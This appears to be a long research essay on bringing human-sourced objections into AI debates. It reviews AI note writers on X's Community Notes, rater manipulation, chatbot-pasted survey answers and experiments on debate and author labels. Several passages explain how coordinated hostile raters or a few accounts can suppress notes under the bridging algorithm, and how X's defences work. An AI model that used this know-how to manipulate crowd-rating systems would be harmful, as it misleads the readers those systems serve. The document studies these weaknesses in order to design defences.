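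The low success rate also partly reflects which posts get Collaborative Notes. For 76.5% of them, neither a human nor an AI had proposed an ordinary note. These posts may be harder to correct, or they may be less visible. Of the posts where a Collaborative Note did become Helpful, 65.9% had no other Helpful note.

### Writing for approval

The Community Writer uses ratings to choose posts, train its model, filter drafts and delete failed notes. This spares volunteers a lot of reading. R Street calculates that AI accounts overall used 304 ratings per Helpful note, compared with 908 for human writers. But approval is an imperfect measure of what readers need, because they may need a correct statement that divides people and so can fail to win approval.

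DiResta built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms and describes one such case. Influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed this. Both people and AI accounts proposed notes, but none passed.

Under X's quota, such attempts lower the number of notes an AI account can submit. Suppose an account gets 20 Helpful notes out of every 100 on easy subjects, with none rated Not Helpful, and so can submit 500 notes a day. If it adds an equal number of notes on election rumours and only 5 in 100 of those are rated Helpful, its hit rate falls to 12.5% and its daily limit to 125, provided that the unsuccessful ones have at least ten ratings. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan expects one AI writer to have a low helpfulness rating because it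 covers only American politics and elections.

AI accounts still seem to write notes about politics. In R Street's data, 15.8% of their political notes were rated Helpful, compared with 5.7% of human ones. The choice of posts inflates this gap too, but a neutral tone probably helps on divisive subjects. The loss is more likely to affect particular claims on which one side rejects any correction.

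An AI writer also depends on people to find things out. DiResta's system often can't read state and local government websites, because many block automated visitors. Election officials may explain an incident on Facebook, which the system can't retrieve either, so it can't use the explanation until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. When a rumour is new, somebody has to investigate before there is anything to retrieve. A contributor who can read the official's post or phone the office could supply the missing fact at once.

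### One company runs the main writers

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Miller and colleagues later disclosed that the Community Writer uses several accounts, and DiResta reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Indicator and R Street therefore both seem to have been mistaken about who was behind most of the notes. Indicator credited "hobbyists and researchers", and R Street described the most productive AI writers as small-scale operators.

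Note writing was already concentrated. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* reports that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of Helpful notes in 2024. But those authors were many different people who could notice different things, whereas six accounts that share models, filters and training data will tend to overlook the same posts and facts.

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) found related worries among professional fact-checkers when they interviewed 29 of them, from organisations working in 41 countries, for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. Many already used AI and thought it could help with drafting and summarising. They feared that a system built in one part of the world would misread claims from another, and that its mistakes would sound confident. They wanted human supervision, with professionals investigating complex or dangerous claims and volunteers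 adding quick context to simpler ones. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, so the answers mostly reflect expectations rather than experience of AI notes on X.

X responds that people remain in charge. Keith Coleman, the X vice-president responsible for Community Notes, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number on display. Miller and colleagues add that X has published the Community Writer's code and that its notes have the same raters and scoring rules as everyone else's.

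These safeguards protect against bad notes but do less about missing ones, because raters can only judge notes that somebody has proposed. Users can request a note, but the Community Writer may decide that the post is unpromising, and X sets the quotas and feeds for the Community Writer's competitors. The main protection against omissions is still people who can write notes without an AI system's approval, so it matters whether AI is discouraging them from writing. R Street found that they were still writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, with no clear decline as AI output grew. By June, the Community Writer alone was proposing 41% of all notes, but R Street's data end too early to show how people responded.

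## Manipulation, careless input and submissions written by AI

A system that relies on outsiders to notice what AI has missed also relies on their honesty and attention. In the high street dispute, a campaign group might tell its members to mark down every objection to the closure. Shoppers might mark down the traders' objections without being told to, because they find them unconvincing. One participant might rate everything helpful without reading it, and another might paste in a chatbot's answer. A defence against one of these problems often does nothing about the others.

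The ratings alone seldom show which problem has occurred. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that many notes lose their Helpful status, but could not clearly distinguish between personal bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. A simulation avoids this difficulty because the researchers decide in advance which raters are honest.

### Good notes that honest raters hide

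Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, invented 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. They gave every note a true helpfulness and every rater a viewpoint and a degree of leniency, then generated 1.8 million ratings. They ran X's published algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the truth, using two main error rates:

suppression rate = helpful notes left unpublished / all helpful notes

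pollution rate = unhelpful notes published / all notes published

If 100 notes are helpful and the software publishes 80 notes, of which 60 are helpful, the suppression rate is 40% and the pollution rate is 25%.

In an ideal test, where 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, suppression was 1.3% and pollution was 7.0%. With a realistic number of ratings per note, the algorithm hid roughly 40% of helpful notes even under mild conditions. It hid over 80% when raters differed widely in leniency, probably because a few ratings are not enough to distinguish a strict rater from a poor note.

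Suppression also rose when people mostly rated notes from their own side, which leaves the software with little evidence of agreement across sides. Truong and colleagues say polarisation among raters also causes errors, but they attribute the highest suppression rates to uneven leniency and one-sided rating. When the notes themselves were strongly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful.

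These errors are less damaging than they sound, because "unhelpful" includes notes that fall just below the threshold. In the baseline simulation, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication. The greater harm came from good notes that were never shown. Evidence from real ratings is consistent with this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined the system across 13 countries and concluded that requiring cross-party support leaves the most divisive posts without notes.

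A debate organiser can reduce one-sided rating cheaply by giving every participant objections from both sides to rate.

### A hostile minority

Truong and colleagues then made some of the raters hostile. These raters behaved normally except when a note was good enough to publish, and then they reversed their rating. When about 12% of raters did this every time, without coordinating, the system published only unhelpful notes.

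The breakdown is sudden because of the filter that drops raters who often disagree with the provisional results. When hostile raters are rare, the filter removes almost all of them. When they make up more than about 12% of raters, they shift the results so far that their own ratings no longer look unusual.

Coordinated hostile raters had to make up about 20% of all raters to hide every note from the side they targeted. The other side's notes were unaffected. Under the worst combination of polarisation and selective rating among the honest majority, 5% was enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes.

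Twelve percent of X's roughly 1.3 million contributors would be about 156,000 people, while 12% of a group of forty discussing a high street would be about five.

Truong and colleagues describe only one safeguard in their simulation, the filter, but the live system has others. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), researchers at Stanford and X, found that a small coordinated group could sometimes make a weak note appear to have support from people who usually disagree. X has deployed a defence against this, and the paper also lists older safeguards. The software looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and can discard them. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and it requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. It also uses the reasons raters tick, such as inaccuracy or abuse, which the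 main formula ignores.

The 12% figure is therefore not a prediction for X. But several of these safeguards stop bad notes from appearing, so they don't help a good note that hostile raters have hidden. The simulation is also a warning to anyone who copies the bridging formula without X's protections.

### Five accounts in a British election

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 British election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They wrote notes, sometimes identically worded, arguing that the posts needed no correction, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the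 election.

Notes on these posts disappeared more often than usual, and a high proportion of those the group targeted lost their Helpful status. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts and reports that their arguments were sometimes right. Some of the notes might have disappeared anyway, since notes on contentious subjects often do.

Five accounts are a negligible share of all contributors, but people choose which notes to rate, so a small group can make up a large share of the raters on one note. The median human-written note in the study by De and colleagues had only 23 ratings, though notes on a prime minister's posts presumably attract many more. A debate organiser should therefore look at who rated each objection as well as the whole pool of participants.

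### When a few raters do most of the work

Even without manipulation, a small number of people supply most of the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calculates that the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of all ratings on X and the most active 10% gave 61.5%. These people largely determine the viewpoint scale that the software uses to assess everyone else.

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, tested how much the most active raters matter by deleting their ratings and running X's algorithm again. Without the ten most active people, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes (3.0%) lost that status, and 7,768 notes stopped being Not Helpful. More results changed as more people were removed, up to 10,000, which is still under 1% of all raters.

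Although 3% of visible notes disappeared when only ten raters were removed, this doesn't show that the ten had distorted anything. Many of those notes may have needed their ratings to stay visible. Nudo and colleagues did not delete the same number of ratings from ordinary raters for comparison, so the result can't separate the influence of the ten raters' opinions from the effect of having fewer ratings.

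Their opinions are also of some concern. Nudo and colleagues inferred people's political leanings from how they rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. The most active tenth of raters were more sharply divided than the rest, and leaned Republican. Raters also kept returning to posts by the same authors. The typical number of different authors per rater levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 if they had chosen at random.

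A limit on each person's ratings would reduce this influence, but others might not do the work that is lost. X's recalculation without the most active 0.1% of raters is gentler, because a note that depends on them keeps its ratings and is only delayed until it collects more.

### Fake comments and borrowed answers

Fake submissions predate chatbots. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments in the 2017 proceeding on internet regulation were fake. One college student used software to submit more than 7 million under invented names, and a campaign funded by broadband companies submitted millions more in the names of real people who had not agreed. Much of the text was repetitive, and software can easily group near-identical comments, but a language model can now word every copy differently.

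In ordinary surveys, the more common problem is real people who submit a chatbot's words. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that 34% of participants recruited online had used AI to help with written answers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the survey covered about 800 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. About a quarter used AI sometimes, and under 10% used it very often. Many were practically professional respondents, as 40% had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours.

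*A Penny for Your Prompts* looked for AI use in a single survey, in July and August 2025, by recording whether its 250 participants pasted text or switched tabs. It reported suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The Prolific figure is compatible with the 34%, because someone who sometimes uses AI won't use it in every survey. Both of the newer figures are estimates, since the researchers couldn't confirm who had used AI, and they include people who only wanted their grammar corrected. AI agents that can fill in a whole survey by themselves were not widely available when the survey ran.

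### What copying does to independence

The case for human-sourced objections depends on people missing different things than the AI advocates do. An answer copied from a chatbot will usually leave out what the chatbot missed, even when a person submits it.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. Two advocates both missed a consideration with probability 0.258, and three independent people, who each missed it 60% of the time, reduced this to 0.056. Now suppose that a share *c* of submissions come from AI and never contain anything that both advocates missed. The chance that the reader never hears of the consideration becomes

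0.258 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.6)³

| Share copied from AI | Chance that the reader never hears of it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.056 |
| 10% | 0.068 |
| 34% | 0.103 |
| 80% | 0.201 |

At 80%, the organiser would need 19 contributors to do as well as three people who wrote their own answers. This figure is somewhat too pessimistic, because a contributor might use a different model or ask it a better question. But the organiser would also overestimate the support for an argument, since twenty people who paste the same point look like twenty people who thought of it separately.

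AI answers are also too positive for collecting objections, which requires people who are willing to be negative. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared AI answers with human ones written before ChatGPT and found that the AI answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups.

Not all AI help does harm. The most common reason people gave for using it was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. A resident who knows the ambulance route and asks a chatbot to tidy the sentence has still supplied information the advocates lacked, and the tidier version may score high enough on quality to be kept when the original would not. Asking contributors how they know something is therefore more useful than banning AI-written text. A chatbot can invent an answer, but most people who paste AI text are probably trying to save time, and few will bother to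 fabricate one.

Asking people not to use AI is also free. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, none of the 50 Prolific participants who received this request appeared to use it, although so few did without the request that the difference could be due to chance. Preventing people on Mechanical Turk from pasting text worked less well. The quality of the answers fell, apparently because people who want to finish quickly will write poor answers if they can't copy fluent ones.

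### Earned rights and required sources

Twitter's original defence was to make people earn the right to write notes by rating other people's. According to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, newcomers needed a score of five, and contributors could lose the right if they wrote several unhelpful notes. Contributors also needed a verified phone number and an account at least six months old.

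The company soon extended the rule to existing contributors, saying that it had greatly increased the average quality of notes, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. Its statement included no figures. The average would likely rise even if the rule excluded a few people with something unusual to say along with some careless writers. The main drawback is the pressure to conform that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe.

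A required source is a fairer test of a factual claim because it doesn't depend on the contributor's record, and it makes the claim easier to check. But the requirement excludes people who know something from experience. It also does little to keep out AI, since models are good at finding links, and X already requires AI note writers to include them. A source therefore doesn't show whether a person thought of the claim.

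### Choosing raters at random

An organised group has less influence if its members can't choose what to rate, and X has deployed a defence based on this idea. X already invites contributors to rate particular notes, and the software now calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note can't become Helpful. Everyone can still rate freely, so the check doesn't reduce the number of ratings.

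The organizers of a small debate could assign all raters at random. If five of forty participants are hostile and eight randomly chosen participants rate each objection, the chance that four or more of the eight are hostile is about 0.3%. If participants chose which objections to rate, all five hostile participants could rate the same one.

Random assignment also keeps people away from the objections they know about. If only one of the forty can confirm the ambulance route, there is an 80% chance they won't be among the eight who rate that objection. An organiser can address this by letting anyone comment on an objection while counting only the assigned ratings.

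### Giving careful raters more weight

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose a change to the rating formula that reduces the influence of careless people without excluding them. In the standard formula, every rater's opinion counts equally once the software has allowed for viewpoint and leniency. The new version gives each rater a sensitivity, which measures how closely their past ratings followed the quality of the notes:

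predicted rating = overall mean + leniency + sensitivity × note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

Let *d* be what remains of a rating after subtracting the mean, leniency and viewpoint terms. Without the penalty for large numbers, a note's helpfulness is

sum of (sensitivity × *d*) / sum of (sensitivity²)

If a careful rater with sensitivity 1.2 has *d* = 0.6 and a careless one with sensitivity 0.5 has *d* = −0.2, the note's score is (0.72 − 0.10) / (1.44 + 0.25) = 0.37. A plain average of the two *d* values would be 0.20.

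Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. For notes that attracted many ratings, the new formula needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, or about 15 instead of 20. Accuracy means closeness to the score that the same formula gave later, so a formula that was consistently wrong could still count as accurate. But the new formula also came closer to the truth on simulated data, where the researchers knew how helpful each note was.

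To test resistance to abuse, Goyal and colleagues replaced some people's real ratings with purely partisan votes, random votes or constant approval. The sensitivity of these raters fell to about 0.5, while that of honest raters stayed near 1. In a separate test, groups of established raters marked down good notes from the other side, and the new formula reduced the damage to those notes' scores by 8–39%. This protection is modest. The attackers in that test began with good reputations, and the researchers acknowledge that people could gain influence by rating honestly for a while and then exploit it.

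Their results also count against a simpler remedy that Alimohammadi and colleagues suggested, which is to give more weight to raters whose ratings the formula predicts well. When Goyal and colleagues calculated a similar weight, it rose sharply with how extreme a rater's viewpoint was, because committed partisans are very predictable. Sensitivity avoids most of this problem by rewarding only the part of a rating that viewpoint can't explain.

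The method disadvantages experts who disagree with everyone else. A specialist who spots a flaw that other raters miss gains influence only if later ratings agree. Otherwise, the formula scores the specialist as careless. The method also needs many ratings from each person. Goyal and colleagues split each person's ratings in half and measured sensitivity in both halves. The results correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but at only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50, so scores from a single debate among strangers would be mostly noise.

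### Checking that contributors are real people

Proof of personhood means checking that every account belongs to a different living person, for example by having people register in person or scan an iris. This would have stopped most of the fake comments of 2017. It does not stop a real person from pasting in a chatbot's answer, or fifty real members of a campaign group from coordinating their submissions.

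Selvam and colleagues note that requiring older accounts or more thorough phone verification would make manipulation more expensive but would also exclude legitimate contributors. In a local dispute, those contributors might include people without the right documents and a market trader who doesn't want to give their name when criticising the council that licenses them. Their interests may be the ones that nobody has represented.

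A recruited panel avoids some of these problems, because the organiser decides whom to invite and can leave the identity checks to a recruitment company. It can also be cheap. *A Penny for Your Prompts* paid participants $1.25 for a five-minute survey, so 300 people would cost $375 before fees. The difference between Prolific and Mechanical Turk shows that the choice of company can matter more than any rule in the survey. A general panel seldom includes the people a decision affects. To reach them, an organiser could visit the market and interview ten traders. Each answer would take far longer to collect, but the traders would have little opportunity to consult a chatbot.

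### Published data and audits

X publishes its scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Truong et al., Nudo et al. and Goyal et al. all depended on these releases. Outsiders can't repeat their work on Meta's or TikTok's systems because neither company releases the same material. The organiser of a small debate could publish every submission and rating with the names removed.

Publication lets people who want to manipulate a system study it as easily as researchers can, and in a small town, neighbours may recognise a contributor from what they wrote. Audits also tend to come late. Indicator's account of the British operation, for example, appeared more than a year after the election.

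Each of these defences adds a hurdle that reduces the pool of volunteers, and that pool is no longer growing. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission from a non-profit research group, used the public data to show that the numbers of ratings and active raters had stayed roughly flat for two years.

### When a true objection looks like a fake one

A true objection that nobody else has thought of can look exactly like a fabricated one. Either may come from one person with no track record, match no other submission and attract few ratings. Defences that reward agreement, such as earned rights and quality-sensitive scoring, will hold back both.

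The method of Goyal and colleagues reduces this conflict to a single setting, the sensitivity each newcomer starts with. They set it to 1, which gives a new rater the same influence as an average one. Starting newcomers at 0 would resist manipulation better, because people would have to earn any influence, but it would ignore the resident who came only to confirm the ambulance route.

Suppose an organiser has 100 submissions that match no known argument, and 10 of them are true and useful. A strict filter might keep 4 of the useful submissions and 9 of the others, while a loose one might keep 9 and 45. If checking each submission that gets through takes five minutes, the strict filter saves about three and a half hours compared with the loose one but loses five more good objections. For a debate about closing a street, the extra hours of checking are clearly worthwhile, but a platform with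 thousands of submissions a day can't make the same choice.

The right amount of suspicion also depends on the type of objection. It hardly matters who reports the ambulance route or points out the displaced traffic, because other people can check both. The speaker's identity matters more for a claim about what traders need, because an invented trader has no interests to consider.

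## How an objection reaches the reader and what it changes

Once an organiser has chosen an objection, it can enter the debate as a note beside an advocate's text, a point that both advocates must answer, a third voice, or a request to revise the text.

In an invented example, a council is considering replacing a bus line with vans that passengers book by phone. One advocate argues that the vans will collect people from their doors and cost less on quiet evenings. The other replies that waiting times will be unpredictable and that some older people will struggle to book. Ruth, who uses a wheelchair, tried to board during a trial and reports that none of the vans has a ramp, which neither advocate has mentioned.

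| How the objection enters | What the reader might see |
|---|---|
| Note beside the text | Next to "The vans will collect every passenger from their door", a note from Ruth: "I use a wheelchair and couldn't board. None of the trial vans has a ramp." |
| Point both advocates must answer | Ruth's report, then one advocate's answer that the operator can order vans with ramps, and the other's that wheelchair users would have no service until they arrive |
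| Third voice | The same exchange, then Ruth's reply that the operator has been promising ramps since the spring |
| Request to revise | "Vans with suitable access will collect every passenger from their door" |

### A note beside the text

A note keeps Ruth's own words and shows that a passenger wrote them, but readers can easily skip it. If the debate continues, the advocate for the vans can write in its next turn that the contract "covers accessibility", and that claim will appear without Ruth's objection because her note is attached to an earlier sentence. A screenshot of the advocate's speech could also easily leave out the note.

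Community Notes provide the best evidence on whether people act on notes like this. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note, 6,757 of which received a visible one. It compared each of these 6,757 with a combination of posts without a visible note, built so that its reposts, likes, replies and views had grown in the same way until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, notes reduced new reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. Reductions were larger for moderately long notes in simple language.

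*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period and used a different method. It compared the change in reposts after a note appeared with the change for similar posts that had no visible note, and found a 61.2% reduction in reposts. The effect was smaller for political posts and for posts from accounts with many followers.

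Notes reduced reposts over a post's whole life by only 11.6% in the first study and 14.9% in the second, because most of the sharing happened before the notes appeared. The figures from Slaughter and colleagues imply that about three quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note came before it appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes appearing two hours after the post would have reduced total reposts by 52.3%. An organiser who collects objections before publishing a debate avoids this delay.

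Whether people share a post doesn't always show whether they believe it, however. Someone may still believe a post but not want to be seen passing it on with a correction attached, and someone else may share a post to mock it. *Trust the crowd* (Vu and Saling, 2026) measured belief and willingness to share separately by asking 102 X users about claims on homelessness before and after they saw fact-checks. With notes in the style of Community Notes, average belief in the false claims fell from 55.0 to 47.4 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to repost them fell from 28.7 to 26.3. On average, readers still thought the false claims were about as likely to be true as not. The experiment had no group without fact-checks, so part of the change may come from asking people the same question twice.

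Readers trust a correction more when it includes an explanation. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Depending on the group, the misleading posts carried no warning, a warning without an explanation from either experts or other users, or a real Community Note. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert warning, 0.57 for the users' warning and 0.63 for the note. The users' warning and the note both came from ordinary users, so the explanation seems to be why readers trusted the note more.

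The notes also made people rate the misleading posts as 9.6 percentage points more misleading, compared with 7.1 for the expert warning and 6.0 for the users' warning. Ruth's note should therefore say what happened when she tried to board, because a label such as "disputed" wouldn't explain what was wrong. All the notes in this experiment had already earned Helpful status on X, so the results don't show whether readers would have noticed a bad one.

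### Making both advocates answer

If the organiser gives Ruth's report to both advocates and requires a reply, neither can ignore it, and the reader sees how well it withstands their replies. This also gives the advocate for the vans its best opportunity to explain the problem away. It could reply that the operator can order vans with ramps, which may be true but doesn't show that the operator will. A reader in a hurry could conclude that the problem is solved. The other advocate can point out the gap, but it has no information about the promises made since the spring.

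If the organiser prints Ruth's words above the answers, the reader can see that she raised the objection. By the next round, though, both advocates may be discussing "accessibility" as if they had raised it themselves.

Experiments with lay judges suggest that people are considerably less likely to be misled by a fluent wrong answer when an opponent argues against it. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 68 people judged claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single advisor. When the advisor argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time. Depending on their initial confidence, judges changed 12–20% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones in the debates and 27–41% in the single-advisor sessions, even though the advisor argued for the truth in about half of those sessions.

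Debate's advantage over a single advisor was clearest among people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate but fell from 63.4% to about 56% with the advisor. Among people with sceptical views, accuracy rose with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with the advisor.

Judges in these debates could question either advocate in each of the three rounds. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to making advocates answer a person. But judges could also question the single advisor, so the comparison doesn't show what effect the questions had. The judges were also non-experts asking about what they had just read, whereas Ruth has a fact to report.

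### A third voice

Making Ruth a third voice in the debate lets her reply when the advocate answers her objection. Her reply about the operator's broken promises is the most damaging point anyone makes about the vans in this example, and she would have had no reason to mention it before the advocate brought up new orders. However, she has to be available throughout the debate, and a single objection may take up as much space as either side's whole case.

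An AI system could speak for her, but it would have only the information she had given it. When the advocate mentioned ordering vans with ramps, the system would have to ask her or guess.

It might also hide where the objection came from, and some systems are designed to do this. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee and Kim, 2025) describes an AI devil's advocate for workplace groups that rewords a dissenting member's private objection and presents it as its own, to protect junior people from pressure by their seniors.

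*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", with mixed results. In one condition, the AI posted only its own counterarguments, which improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another, it also reworded the junior's private messages and posted them among its own, so that nobody could tell which were which. Juniors then contributed more, but felt less safe and less satisfied. The experiment studied the experience of people in a group chat, so it doesn't show how an outside reader would have judged the objections.

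Hiding the source of an objection removes evidence for the reader. "The vans may not have ramps" sounds like speculation when an AI system says it, but Ruth is a witness. If she needs protection, the organiser can describe her as "a wheelchair user who tried to board during the trial" instead of naming her.

A third voice also adds more than extra discussion, which seems to do little by itself. Carro and colleagues had some participants read a debate and then discuss the question with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers. Participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In groups of people who talked to each other, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining judgements without further discussion looked more promising. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy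 was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. The AI models in the discussions had no first-hand knowledge to add, and the people were non-experts, so these results are a poor guide to what someone like Ruth would contribute.

### A request to revise

Revision produces the shortest and smoothest text, but the text no longer mentions Ruth. "Vans with suitable access" sounds like it describes the service, although no such vans exist. The advocate has accepted the objection, but this wording removes its force.

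Collaborative Notes and the Habermas Machine both use human criticism to revise AI drafts, but the model doing the revising has no side to defend. Asking an advocate to incorporate an objection to its own case creates a conflict of interest. Revision is safer for small errors, such as a wrong fare, because the advocate gains little from choosing the wording. For anything more serious, the organiser could show the original sentence, the objection and the new sentence together, though the result would be much like a note.

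### Telling readers who is speaking

Three of these ways can show the reader that a person raised the objection. Results differ on how much this matters, partly because the experiments measure different things.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies that few people have strong views on (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label lowered this by about one point compared with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would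 share it.

The label mattered more in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). People discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that was labelled as either a human or an AI. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points with the human label and 7.9 with the AI label. People considered the supposed human more neutral, which may explain part of the gap.

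The measured gap may also be too large, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and those people may have been harder to persuade. An earlier experiment on conspiracy theories in general used almost the same method and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health topics, and perhaps warier of AI than they used to be.

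The most worrying result for an organiser is that people rated fallacious comments as more logical when told a human had written them. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Each participant saw the same author label throughout, or none, and the comments did not depend on the label. On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 3.37 as written by a human with AI assistance, 2.53 as AI-written, and 2.40 with no label. Labels made no difference to ratings of the sound comments.

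A "human" label may therefore do little to help a good objection while making readers more forgiving of a bad one. It could have the same effect when people choose which objections to show. Miller and colleagues report that the form raters use to judge notes on X identifies the AI-written ones. A label that says how the contributor knows something, such as "tried to board during the trial", would probably help, because it gives readers a specific reason to believe Ruth about the ramps without encouraging them to defer to her about the cost of evening services. None of these experiments tested such a label.

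### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have added human-sourced objections to a two-sided AI debate and measured whether readers' judgements became more accurate. The experiments with lay judges come closest, showing that debate can improve accuracy when AI supplies all the arguments. Research on Community Notes shows that a short correction beside a post can change whether people share it and how misleading they think it is, but nobody in those studies argued against the correction. The label experiments show how readers respond to who they are told wrote a text, but not the value of what a real person knows, because the wording stayed the same or came from the same chatbot.

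A direct test would show some readers a debate alone and others the same debate with a human objection. A third group would need to see the debate with an AI-written objection of the same length, since any improvement might otherwise come from the extra text. Some objections should be false, to measure how often readers accept those too. The questions would also need known answers, so the test could ask whether a wheelchair user could have travelled on the trial vans, but not whether the council should replace the bus. Researchers could compare the four ways of adding an objection by asking readers a day later what the objection was and who had raised it.

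Such an experiment would have to be large. If 70% of readers judge correctly after the debate alone and the objection raises this to 75%, a study needs about 1,250 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A rise to 80% would require about 290 in each group. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants across five conditions, and Rahman and colleagues' 448 debates came from only 68 people. Experiments of that size could easily miss a modest but worthwhile benefit.
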